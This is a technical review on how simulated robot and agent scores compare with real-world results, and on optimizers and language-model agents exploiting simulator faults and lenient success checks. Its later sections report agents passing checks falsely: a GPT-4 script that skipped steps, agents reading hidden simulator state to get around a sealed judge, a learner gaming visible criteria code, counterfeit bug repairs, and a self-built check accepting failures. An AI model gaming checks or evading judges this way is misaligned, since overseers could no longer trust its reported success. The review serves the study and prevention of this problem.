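Chemists searching for new drugs face the same problem, though they use no rollouts. They train a classifier on known molecules to predict whether a new one will act on a certain protein, then use an optimizer to design molecules that get high scores from the classifier. The classifier is a very simple world model, with one action (make this molecule) and one outcome.

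In 2019, Renz and colleagues tested this in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. They split the known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule is active. The optimizer used only the scores of one classifier, trained on the first half. The other two were controls, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the second half. If the designed molecules were really active, all three classifiers should have scored them about equally. Instead, the score being optimized rose above the scores from both controls.

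The two controls separate two sources of error. A gap between classifiers trained on the same molecules can come only from chance differences in training, since nothing else differs between them. Any further gap to the classifier trained on the other half comes from peculiarities of the molecules in the first half. The controls are held-out simulators, and they detected errors that could not be found from the optimized classifier's scores alone.

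Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto disputed the interpretation in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules* (2022). They showed that the classifiers already disagreed about existing molecules, before any optimizer had designed new ones. When they built better classifiers, the optimized molecules scored well on the controls too. Their result implies that poor models were to blame and that the optimizer contributed less than it first seemed. Still, a chemist who sees only a poor model's scores can't tell how many of its top picks are errors. Neither team made the molecules, so agreement among classifiers is the only evidence that any of them would work.

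Designs optimized in a learned simulator sometimes also perform well in a conventional one. In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (2022), Allen and colleagues at DeepMind optimized the shapes of tools and surfaces that steer flowing water, and of wing sections with low drag. They followed gradients back through hundreds of simulated steps, which is about as direct a way as any to find simulator errors that make a design look better than it is. They scored the designs in conventional, hand-written simulators. The water designs beat those found by methods that sample many candidates, and the wing sections were about as good as those from a specialized solver.

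The designs held up even though the training data for the water tasks looked quite different from the tasks themselves, probably because the simulator makes local predictions. It represents water as particles and predicts how each one moves from the positions and motions of its near neighbours. A tool with a completely new shape still consists of small patches of surface, and the training data contain many examples of water meeting such patches. The optimizer could therefore move far from the recorded scenes while the predictions stayed accurate. A video model that predicts whether a gripper holds a piece of fruit lacks this advantage, because the outcome can depend on a few millimetres of contact that the recordings barely show.

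The conventional simulators used to judge the designs were of the same kind that had produced the training data. The learned simulator matched them closely enough that designs found by a thorough search still performed well in the test, but any error in the conventional simulators would have carried over into both the designs and the test.

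## How well does a simulated score predict the real one?

Researchers test how well simulated scores predict real ones by running the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. Many developers skip this comparison. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, found that reports rarely state how simulated results relate to real ones. When researchers have compared the scores, agreement has ranged from almost none to nearly perfect. The closest agreement mostly comes from policies that never trained in the simulator, so it is weak evidence about plans that an optimizer found there.

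### Robots that slid along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which agents learn to navigate 3D scans of buildings. In 2019, a public competition ran entirely in Habitat. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether such results would hold on a robot.

The researchers trained nine navigation agents in Habitat by reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each. The agents differed in their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings used for training. The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and was new to all the agents. The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in it in three layouts, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent made each of five trips per layout three times, both in the scan and on a small wheeled robot. That gave 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones.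 The real runs took 40.5 hours, while a computer can do the simulated ones in under a minute.

A trip succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 cm of its goal. Across the nine agents, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none. Eight of the nine agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their real success rates varied widely. A second score, SPL, gives less credit for a success when the agent takes a detour. The correlation for SPL was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order on the real robot.

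Much of the trouble came from how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent walked into an obstacle at an angle, Habitat slid it along the surface instead of stopping it. Many simulators and game engines do this because it makes movement smooth for human players. Agents learned to push forward against an obstacle and slide around it. Habitat measured the step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the obstacle, so an agent's path could be recorded as shorter than the shortest possible path. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

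The researchers turned sliding off in the test simulator, without retraining any agent. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. They had also tried adding random errors to the agents' movements, at ten strengths, but the best setting was no noise. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model, which came from measurements on the same type of robot, may not have matched conditions in the room. Noise did seem to help in training, since with each type of sensor, the agent trained with full noise had a higher real SPL than the one trained with half as much.

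The improved correlations are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents. Nine agents is also a small sample, so the usual approximation gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.4 to 0.97, for a correlation of 0.844.

All nine agents trained in Habitat, but only three trained with sliding on. Two of those three each scored an SPL of 0.80 in the original simulator but only 0.61 and 0.58 on the robot, and at least five of the nine reversals involved one of them. But the largest overstatement was for an agent trained without sliding, which scored 0.69 in the simulator and 0.44 on the robot. Presumably sliding also helped agents that ran into boxes by accident.

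A separate test in other scanned buildings gives a rough idea of how much the agents had come to depend on the fault. Turning sliding off there cost the three agents that had trained with it 0.27 SPL on average, and the other six 0.17. (The three had also trained without noise, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.)

The agent with the highest SPL in the faulty simulator was also the best one on the real robot. It scored 0.81 in that simulator, just ahead of the two sliders at 0.80. With sliding turned off, its lead over the runner-up grew to 0.06.

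### Three measures of agreement

The correlation that Kadian and colleagues used is *Pearson's r*. If each policy has a simulated score s and a real score v, with averages s̄ and v̄ over all the policies, then

r = Σ(s − s̄)(v − v̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(v − v̄)²).

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Spearman's rank correlation* applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

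Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a measure of how serious the simulator's ranking errors are, called *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so 0 means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

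Suppose four policies have the following success rates on a real robot and in three simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| Policy 3 | 55% | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Policy 4 | 20% | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| Pearson's r | – | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
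| MMRV | – | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0 |

Simulators A and B each swap one pair of neighbouring policies, so they have the same rank correlation. The two policies A swaps are really 5 points apart and the two B swaps are 35 points apart, but only MMRV and Pearson's r reflect the difference. Simulator C ranks every policy correctly but has a mediocre r because it exaggerates the first policy's lead.

None of these measures depends on whether the scores are right. Simulator A's scores are 10 points too low on average, and halving them all would leave its three results unchanged. An engineer who needs a robot to succeed 95% of the time therefore also needs to know the error in the score.

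### High correlations for policies trained on real robots

Li and colleagues tested policies trained on recordings of real robots. SIMPLER, their collection of simulated scenes, places simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background. They adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements. They found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance over about 1,500 episodes.

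A later test with newer policies was less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies on real robots and in three simulators, while changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had zero correlation with it when the visual conditions changed. Each real success rate came from only about 45 trials, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

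In *PolaRiS* (2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt six real scenes in simulation from short video scans. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.90 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark that tests policies on real robots. However, the policies first needed brief extra training on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated demonstrations. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies, and too much of it also lowered the correlation.

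This extra training seems mainly to adapt the policies to simulated images. A policy did as well as before when the researchers combined real images with simulated motion, but its performance fell by about 25% with simulated images and real motion. The policies did not learn the test tasks from the demonstrations, which came from other scenes and tasks.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reached an average correlation of 0.911 without any such adjustment, using policies trained on real data. On the same tasks, PolaRiS without its extra training had a correlation more than 0.59 lower.

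Video world models have also predicted real results well. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's Veo video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy, all trained on human demonstrations with real robots. The model ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks. The researchers then tested the strongest version with a changed background, added distracting toys or a different object to move. Across these changes, the correlation between the version's predicted and real success rates was 0.86. This correlation measures how well the model predicted which changes hurt one policy, not how well it ranked different policies.

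The model's predicted success rates were too low throughout. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs scenes for a physics engine, reports a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks but simulated scores below the real ones. This is some evidence that not every learned simulator exaggerates success, though a video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations might. A hallucination can also spoil a good attempt. In one Veo video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else. People judged the episodes, which lasted only eight seconds, so the result may not carry over to longer tasks with automatic success checks.

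In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video world model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and tested eight publicly available policies from RoboArena in it. Each of the 4,186 rollouts began with the first camera images from a real RoboArena trial and lasted 30 seconds. A vision-language model then graded the robot's progress from 0 to 5. The scores' correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989, and their rank correlation was 0.970.

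The world model sometimes makes an object vanish. A judge that recorded only success or failure would count this as the policy's failure, but this judge's grading scale gives partial credit for progress made before the error. That is reasonable for policies that have never trained in the world model. If an optimizer trained a policy against these grades, the policy could learn to cause such errors after earning the partial credit.

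### How much the reconstruction matters

Small flaws in a simulated copy of a scene can weaken the correlation between simulated and real scores. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in their room scan, the correlation fell by 23%. To test the effect of reconstruction, Verma, Cilio and colleagues built two simulated copies of the same robot station (*Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, 2026).

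The careful copy used object sizes worked out from a printed board of known dimensions, along with estimates of each object's mass and friction. The default copy used sizes judged by eye and the physics engine's standard settings, and it treated hollow objects such as bowls and mugs as filled in. Two existing policies attempted five tasks in both copies and on the real robot, with 20 trials for each combination.

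| | Careful copy | Default copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in score | 7.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Correlation with real scores | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Task-policy pairs consistent with the real robot | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The reduction in score error is statistically clear, but the difference in correlation is not, since its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.87. The researchers work for Kaedim, the company that makes the careful reconstruction pipeline, but an outside firm ran and graded the real trials. The researchers changed the objects, physics and background together, so the study can't show which mattered most.

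The correlation of 0.90 also needs some care, because each point represents one policy on one task. If both policies do better at clearing a table than at stacking blocks, a simulator that reproduces this difference gets a good correlation even if it can't identify the better policy. One policy was clearly better in the real trials on only two of the five tasks. Both copies ranked the policies correctly on one of these tasks and incorrectly on the other.

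Both simulated copies scored one policy too high on the block-stacking task. It averaged 3.5 points out of 30 on the real robot, but 7.75 in the careful copy and 12.75 in the default one. It scored zero in 13 of its 20 real trials but never in simulation. Verma and colleagues think the most likely cause is the way the simulated arm responds to commands, which was the same in both copies. A developer who used one copy as a held-out simulator for the other would have missed this error.

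### Matching the failures

A policy can have the same success rate in two simulators but fail for different reasons in each. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven world models for this mismatch. Their main results use a conventional simulator in place of a real robot, so they measure agreement between two kinds of simulator. Five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, and human experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong.

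The best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with the conventional simulator on success rates, but only 0.052 on how often each policy failed at each stage. Chance can't explain the difference, because rerunning the conventional simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 with its own first results. In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. It failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes in the conventional simulator, but in only 6% in one world model. It failed while placing a block in 16% of episodes in the conventional simulator and 46% in that world model, so a developer who relied on the world model would have worked on placing blocks instead of grasping them.

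Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that caused a large drop in success. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of just 20 points. Across 60 pairs of conditions, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because the researchers looked for pairs with large changes, which gave an inaccurate model more room to err on the low side.

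Still, a planner needs a simulator to get such changes right. When the planner slightly adjusts a grip or an angle, it uses the simulator to find where a good plan becomes a bad one. If the simulator smooths out the drop in score at that point, the simulated score won't steer the planner away from plans that are close to failing.

### Trained in the simulator, or only tested there

The policies in these studies had different relationships with the simulators that scored them.

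| Study | Where the policies had trained | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | In the simulator, by reinforcement learning | 0.18 for success with sliding, 0.844 without |
| Li and colleagues (SIMPLER) | On real recordings | Strong at first; average rank correlation 0.40 in a later test |
| Jain and colleagues | On real recordings, then briefly on a mixture with 10% simulated data | 0.90 |
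| Ranawaka and colleagues | On real recordings | 0.911 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | On real recordings | 0.86 for one policy across changed scenes |
| Jeon and colleagues | Outside the world model | 0.989 |
| Verma and colleagues | Outside both copies | 0.90 and 0.51 |

A policy that never trained in a simulator has had no chance to learn to exploit its errors. Habitat's agents had, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for whatever worked in Habitat, including sliding. The high correlation between their simulated and real scores after the fix shows that a simulator can still rank policies that trained in it, provided that someone finds and removes the faults they exploit.

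The studies differ in too many other ways for the table to isolate the effect of training. Ranawaka and colleagues give a closer comparison. They started with a policy trained on real recordings, which succeeded in 30% of simulated attempts and 28% of real ones on 13 tasks. They then trained two policies further on demonstrations generated in the simulator. The first succeeded in 61% of simulated attempts and 46% of real ones, and the second in 51% and 45%. The extra training improved real success rates, but it also widened the gap between simulated and real success from 2 percentage points to 15 and 6.

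The simulated scores showed no clear pattern on seven other tasks left out of the extra training. They were 11 points too high for the original policy, and 16 and 7 points too high for the other two. These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning, which searches directly for high scores, would give a policy more opportunity to find the simulator's errors.

Jain and colleagues found another warning sign when they trained their policies on LIBERO's own demonstrations and then tested them on its simulated tasks. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. As with Habitat's original success rates, the simulated scores were too close to show which policy was better. Training in the simulator is only one possible reason for the poor match, because LIBERO's scenes also don't copy the real ones.

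### Why a high correlation doesn't certify the winner of a search

If errors are independent and normally distributed, the earlier formula gives r² as the real share of a winning plan's lead over the average plan, where r is the correlation between simulated and real scores. That share is 81% when r is 0.9, but only 36% when r is 0.6.

But the correlation applies only to the set of policies used to measure it, and researchers often choose policies that differ widely in quality. Suppose the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is then 0.97. Near the end of a search, the remaining policies may all be good, and their true success rates may have a standard deviation of only 3 points. With the same simulator errors, the correlation for these policies is 0.51, and only about a quarter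 of the leader's simulated advantage over the others is real.

The errors may not stay the same either. Suppose an optimizer finds a fifth policy for simulator A in the earlier example, one that scores 100% in simulation by exploiting a bug but never succeeds on the real robot. Adding it to the other four changes the correlation from 0.99 to −0.13. The effect would be easier to overlook in a larger study. If a hundred ordinary policies averaged 50% both in simulation and in reality, with a correlation of 0.97, adding the exploit would lower the correlation only to about 0.86. That would still look respectable, even though the policy with the highest simulated score would always fail on the real robot.

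Policies trained on real demonstrations are especially unlikely to reveal such bugs. They mostly imitate what people did with real robots, and a world model such as RoboWorld learns from the same kind of recordings, so the policies tend to stay where its predictions are accurate. Of the studies in the table, only the Habitat study tested policies that had been optimized for reward in the simulator being judged, and it was also the only one that found an exploit.

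The correlation between simulated and real scores can also stop holding even if no one trains a policy in the simulator. Li and colleagues offer SIMPLER as a source of feedback for researchers who want to improve their policies. A laboratory that keeps the designs that score well is in effect searching against the simulator. The original correlation came from policies that this search had not selected, so the laboratory would have to test the designs it kept on a real robot to find out whether the correlation still holds.

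## Do language-model agents produce plans that pass only in simulation?

Language-model agents sometimes produce plans that pass only in simulation, and the clearest published cases involve faulty success checks. When researchers moved agents' programs from a physics engine to a robot, success fell only modestly, and the failures they described look mostly like ordinary simulator error. But nobody has directly tested how often these agents exploit errors in the simulated physics or the success check.

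### How an agent develops a program in a simulator

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RSR*, used such agents to build the simulator as well as the robot's program. Someone films the workspace, and one group of agents builds a copy of the scene for the physics engine MuJoCo. Another agent then writes a program for the task in three passes. In the first pass, the program may read the exact position of every object from the simulator. In the second, it must estimate positions from camera images, as it would on the robot. In the third, the objects, the camera and the robot's movements vary slightly between runs. After each run, the agent receives error messages and recent images, decides whether to continue, retry or rewrite the program, and judges for itself when the task is done.

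The second pass matters because a program that needs exact positions from the simulator's memory can't work on a real robot, however accurate the simulated physics is.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a November 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, reports that Inagaki and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write scripts for a liquid-handling robot. They ran each script in the manufacturer's simulator and returned any errors to the model, for up to five rounds. In 12 of 17 sessions on changing a cell culture's medium, the model produced a script that the simulator accepted. For a longer protocol, one script ran without errors only because it skipped the operations it was supposed to perform.

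An agent that keeps the changes that pass is an optimizer, even if nobody gives it a score to maximize. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 774 revisions while an agent developed programs for ten simulated tasks, and the harder tasks took 25 to 69 fully evaluated versions. That is far fewer than the millions of runs in evolutionary robotics, but the agent also reads where and why each run failed, which gives it much more information than a score would.

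This loop can favour programs that exploit errors in the simulated physics or in the success check. If the simulated gripper holds objects that a real one would drop, the agent may keep a program with a weak grip, which then fails on a real robot. If the success check only tests whether a bottle is in the bin's area, the agent may keep a program that knocks the bottle off the table. With a real robot, the bottle would land much as it did in simulation, which is still not what anyone asked for. A better physics engine would therefore help only with the grip.

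### From the simulator to the robot

Sun and colleagues also rebuilt eight real tasks in MuJoCo, using one remote-controlled demonstration of each task. After the agent developed its programs in the rebuilt scenes, they froze the programs and moved them to the robot. They ran each program ten times in each setting.

| Task | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Apple into bowl | 10 | 9 |
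| Red cup into box | 10 | 9 |
| Spoon onto plate | 10 | 8 |
| Cup into another cup | 10 | 8 |
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 9 |
| Block into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Sorting a block with two arms | 7 | 6 |
| Sweeping a block into a dustpan | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 72 of 80 | 62 of 80 |

The drop is probably real. If the programs were equally reliable in both settings, all eight tasks would do worse on the robot in fewer than one in 250 such experiments. But it looks like ordinary error, because a program that depends on something false, like the route through the locked storeroom, usually fails on nearly every real trial, and no task here had more than two extra failures on the robot.

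The causes of the 18 real failures also suggest that the agent did little to exploit the simulator's errors. Six failures came from vision, when reflections or objects blocking each other made the program misjudge where things were. Four came from steps that ended too early or too late because of sensing errors. The other eight happened during contact, mainly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped as it passed between the arms. Those eight could include some mild exploitation, because if the simulated friction was too high, the agent had no reason to make the program grip more firmly. But sweeping and two-armed sorting were also the hardest tasks in simulation, so the simulator had not hidden their difficulty. Running the agent's early programs on the robot too would settle the question. If their success rate fell as much between simulation and the robot as that of the final programs,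 revising against the simulator had not widened the gap.

The Agentic RSR programs completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the robot. Two failures are too few to show a pattern, and a 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The agent could also take new observations, retry and adjust its approach on the real robot, so it might have corrected a plan that exploited a simulator error before anyone noticed. Li and colleagues also tested Instruct2Act, an older method that writes a program from the instruction without practising in the simulator. It completed 7 tasks in simulation and 5 on the robot. Both methods lost two tasks, so there is no sign here that practising in the simulator widened the gap, though the numbers are very small.

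The worst result came from endoscopy. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a motorised endoscope to steer towards an opening and move through it. They had recordings of one endoscope following a target and of another travelling through a model colon, but none of the insertion itself. Their coding agent combined the two skills in a controller that steered towards the opening and pushed the endoscope forward after four predictions in a row that little bending was needed. When the agent replayed recorded data through the controller, the forward command came more often in frames where the aim was good, as intended.

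On the hardware, the controller failed all 16 attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop. The endoscope typically lunged forward after 0.15 seconds. The replay could not have shown this danger, because its recorded images stay the same whatever the controller does, so a lunge never brings the endoscope up against a wall.

This was a severe error in the test, but there is little reason to call it exploitation. The agent had not tried many controllers and kept the one with the best replay score. If it had, the replay would have given it no reason to avoid lunging. The agent later revised its controllers using the results of real attempts, and success rose over four versions from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21. (The instructions and control settings changed along the way too.)

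These three studies don't rule out simulator faults that an agent could exploit. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboTwin, a widely used set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, contained a hammer weighing 1 gram instead of the real hammer's 600. Four versions of a policy succeeded in 79–87% of hammer trials, but in only 19–27% after the researchers corrected the mass. Success fell partly because the policies had learned with the light hammer. On a task with a fan, retraining at the correct mass raised one policy's success from 38% to 53%. But an agent that developed a program in the original simulator would have had no warning that its grip was too weak for a real hammer.

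Without testing on a real robot, it is sometimes hard to tell whether a policy exploits the simulator's errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), as described in the survey by Li and colleagues, had language models write the reward functions for training simulated humanoids to walk and crawl. Nine of the 67 resulting policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The odd movements might depend on errors in the simulator's physics, or a real humanoid might move just as oddly because the reward functions didn't require natural movement.

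### Success checks that accept failures

Chen and colleagues audited seven simulated benchmarks and found 22 bugs, only some of which let a failed plan pass. In one kitchen benchmark, the starting counter and the destination could be the same object, so a transport task was complete before the robot moved. Other bugs meant that a correct plan could fail. In one task, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the check required the stove to be off.

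The researchers list overly generous checks separately, among four "design limitations". The bottle example is a real case of such a check, from RoboTwin. A policy never grasped the bottle but knocked it off the table, and it rolled into the area that the check accepted. When the researchers also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, that policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while another policy's stayed at 24%. Nobody had optimized these policies against the check, so the false successes were accidents. An agent that keeps whatever passes the check would keep such accidental successes too, and build on them.

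*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) tests whether language models can repair real bugs in navigation software. It installs each repair, drives a simulated robot and compares the robot's behaviour with what a correct repair produces. Tuzikov attacked this check by writing, for each of 11 bugs, a counterfeit repair that made the failure disappear without fixing its cause, and the check accepted all 11.

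One of the bugs made the software divide by zero when someone set a parameter to zero. The proper repair keeps the parameter at a safe value. The fake repair reports that it has applied the change, but stores the new number in a variable that no other code reads. The robot drives the same way with either repair, so checking only its driving can't distinguish them.

Part of the problem was how the check used its measurements. The original rule tested whether each run fell within an accepted range. When Tuzikov instead compared the whole distribution of runs with that of the correct repair, he rejected 4 of the 11 counterfeits and none of five correct repairs. A looser statistical threshold rejected 7 counterfeits, but also one correct repair. The other four counterfeits matched the correct repair's runs too closely for any of these rules to reject them. Catching them would require recording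 more of what happens inside the software.

This shows that the check is vulnerable, but not that agents exploit it. Tuzikov knew the bugs and the criteria, while the models did not see the thresholds and had one attempt per bug. Three Claude models each repaired between 24% and 36% of 33 bugs, according to the check. In the 99 attempts, no model passed the test for a bug by breaking something else that the check covered, although some accepted repairs could be counterfeits that the check missed. Under a weaker check, however, one model, unprompted, removed the failure by disabling a function. A model that could revise its repair after each verdict would have many more chances to arrive at a counterfeit.

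### Agents that judge their own work

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents practise on 330 simulated tasks. They graded the final programs with a sealed judge, a separate program that holds the test scenes and grading code and ignores the agent's claims of success.

The survey by Li and colleagues describes a run in which the agent had to build its own success check, which it calibrated on 16 episodes. The check then declared 699 later rollouts successful, but 91% of them had failed. Each false success ended the attempt, and the agent saved it in its memory as a fact. The run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

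A check can be wrong this often even if it rejects most failures. Suppose a check accepts every real success and 10% of failures, and only 1% of attempts really succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 successes and 99 failures, so 91% of its passes are false. A calibration set of sixteen episodes can easily fail to reveal this problem. Even if all sixteen were failures, the check would have a 19% chance of rejecting them all.

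As a program improves, its remaining failures can also become harder to detect. In a simulated tool-storage task, one of several used by Sun and colleagues, the program succeeded in 176 of 202 late episodes. Of the 26 failures, 24 had passed all the program's own checks, presumably because the agent had already fixed the failures those checks could detect.

In an experiment in the same survey, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a vision-language model as judge. They used successes confirmed by the simulator to improve a simulated controller, raising its success rate from 67% to 97%. Before the improvement, the judge accepted 31% of the failures in which the object was still hovering over the tray. Afterwards it accepted 50%, because a larger share of the remaining objects hung below the tray's rim, where the judge tended to accept them. False passes still fell from 5.0%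 of runs to 0.9%, because far fewer runs failed. The judge became less reliable on hovering failures without being exploited, since no optimizer had used its verdicts.

### Training against a learned judge

When an optimizer uses the judge's verdicts, the number of false passes can grow. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for reinforcement learning. The optimizer wasn't a language-model agent, but agents often rely on the same kind of judge.

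Luo and colleagues trained a policy to make a simulated robot open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They started from the same policy each time and trained it either on scores from Robometer, a judge that estimates the probability of success from eight images, or on the simulator's own signal for completing the task. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

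| Trained on | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's scores | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The physics was the same in both cases, so the judge caused the extra wrong-drawer openings. A developer could easily miss them because success was rising too. Testing the judge beforehand would not have helped much. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most failures in the overall test were easy to recognize because the robot achieved very little.

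The mathematics explains why both outcomes rise together. This kind of training penalizes a policy for moving far from where it started. The ideal result gives each outcome a probability

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the judge gives 0.8 to the right drawer, 0.7 to the wrong drawer and 0.2 to other failures, and β is 0.5. Starting from 17%, 14% and 69%, training moves the three outcomes to about 35%, 23% and 42%. Wrong drawers become more common even though the judge prefers the right one, because they take the place of failures that score much lower.

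Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. The share of trials in which the robot stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not rise in the other two.

The effect also carried over to a real arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's signal in 10.0%. Exploiting a check differs from exploiting the simulated physics in that the simulator can still predict the robot's behaviour well enough for it to carry over, as it did here.

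### Agents that can read the success criteria

An agent has a further advantage if it can read the code of the success check. Huang, Bi and colleagues tested this in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026), using RoboDojo, another set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. One language model wrote the programs that controlled the robot. A second, the learner, studied the results and built a library of code and notes for the first to use. In one version the learner saw only whether each attempt had succeeded, while in the other it also read the check's code and saw partial scores.

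On 16 of the tasks, the criteria did not match the instruction. In one, the criteria required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one, but the instruction never mentioned this requirement. The researchers rewrote the criteria to follow the instructions, then judged the same 320 test episodes per library by both versions.

| What the learner saw | Success under the original criteria | Success under the rewritten criteria |
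|---|---|---|
| The original criteria code and scores | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Only success or failure | 27.8% | 47.2% |

Reading the criteria nearly doubled agents' scores under those criteria but gave no advantage under the rewritten ones. The episodes were identical, so the simulated physics can't explain the change. On nine tasks whose criteria already matched the instruction, reading them didn't help either (80.6% against 83.3%).

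Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on ten tasks, giving the learner the rewritten criteria. Its library then scored 65.0% under those and 13.5% under the originals. On ten new tasks, programs using the library learned from the original criteria succeeded in 71 of 200 attempts, compared with 80 for the library built from success and failure alone and 65 for an empty one. When the learner could see the criteria, about a third of the notes it wrote referred to the criteria code.

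This is milder than knocking a bottle into a bin. The original criteria mostly required more than the instruction did, so the code gave the learner information that the learner arguably should have had from the start. The researchers also wrote the new criteria themselves, though they checked by hand every episode whose verdict changed. The estimate that the lead shrank by 25.9 points is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 54.4. Even so, someone who saw only the original scores would have concluded that one library was far better at the tasks.

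### When a planner knows the simulator's faults

An evolutionary search can find a simulator's bug only by chance, but a language model could also learn about it by reading the code, the documentation or a public bug report. Some agents already use information that their developers meant to keep from them. Wang and colleagues found that agents got around the study's sealed judge in several ways, such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files. Li and colleagues' survey mentions another project, FAEA, whose researchers disqualified two solutions because the agent had read the simulator's internal state or searched exhaustively.

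Agents can also find faults when asked to. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), a language model reads a task's instruction and checker code and proposes situations in which the checker would probably be wrong. The system then creates those situations in the simulator and compares the checker's verdict with images from several angles. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had one agent try to break simulations that other agents had built, using only legal robot actions. It found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations.

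Those agents were looking for faults so that people could fix them. The same skill would probably help an agent exploit those faults, though this is an inference. Several further consequences are also inferences that no experiment has yet tested.

The first concerns how much searching it takes to find a bug. In the earlier example, the bug needed 13 correct yes-or-no choices, and an agent that had read the relevant code could write down all 13 at once. Limiting the number of simulator runs would then offer little protection, and a pass on the first attempt would be much less reassuring than it was for the porter, who chose the route without looking at the map.

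A held-out simulator would also be less useful if it is a well-known physics engine, because the agent may have learned about its weaknesses in training. The agent could then write a plan that passes in both the original simulator and the held-out one without having run the held-out one, even if the test files were sealed off.

Knowing the simulator's faults can also make a planner more reliable. An agent that knows the simulator wrongly sets the hammer's weight at 1 gram could use a firmer grip than the simulator requires, which an evolutionary search would not do. Whether an agent does this probably depends on whether its training rewarded programs for working in the real world or only for passing in simulation.

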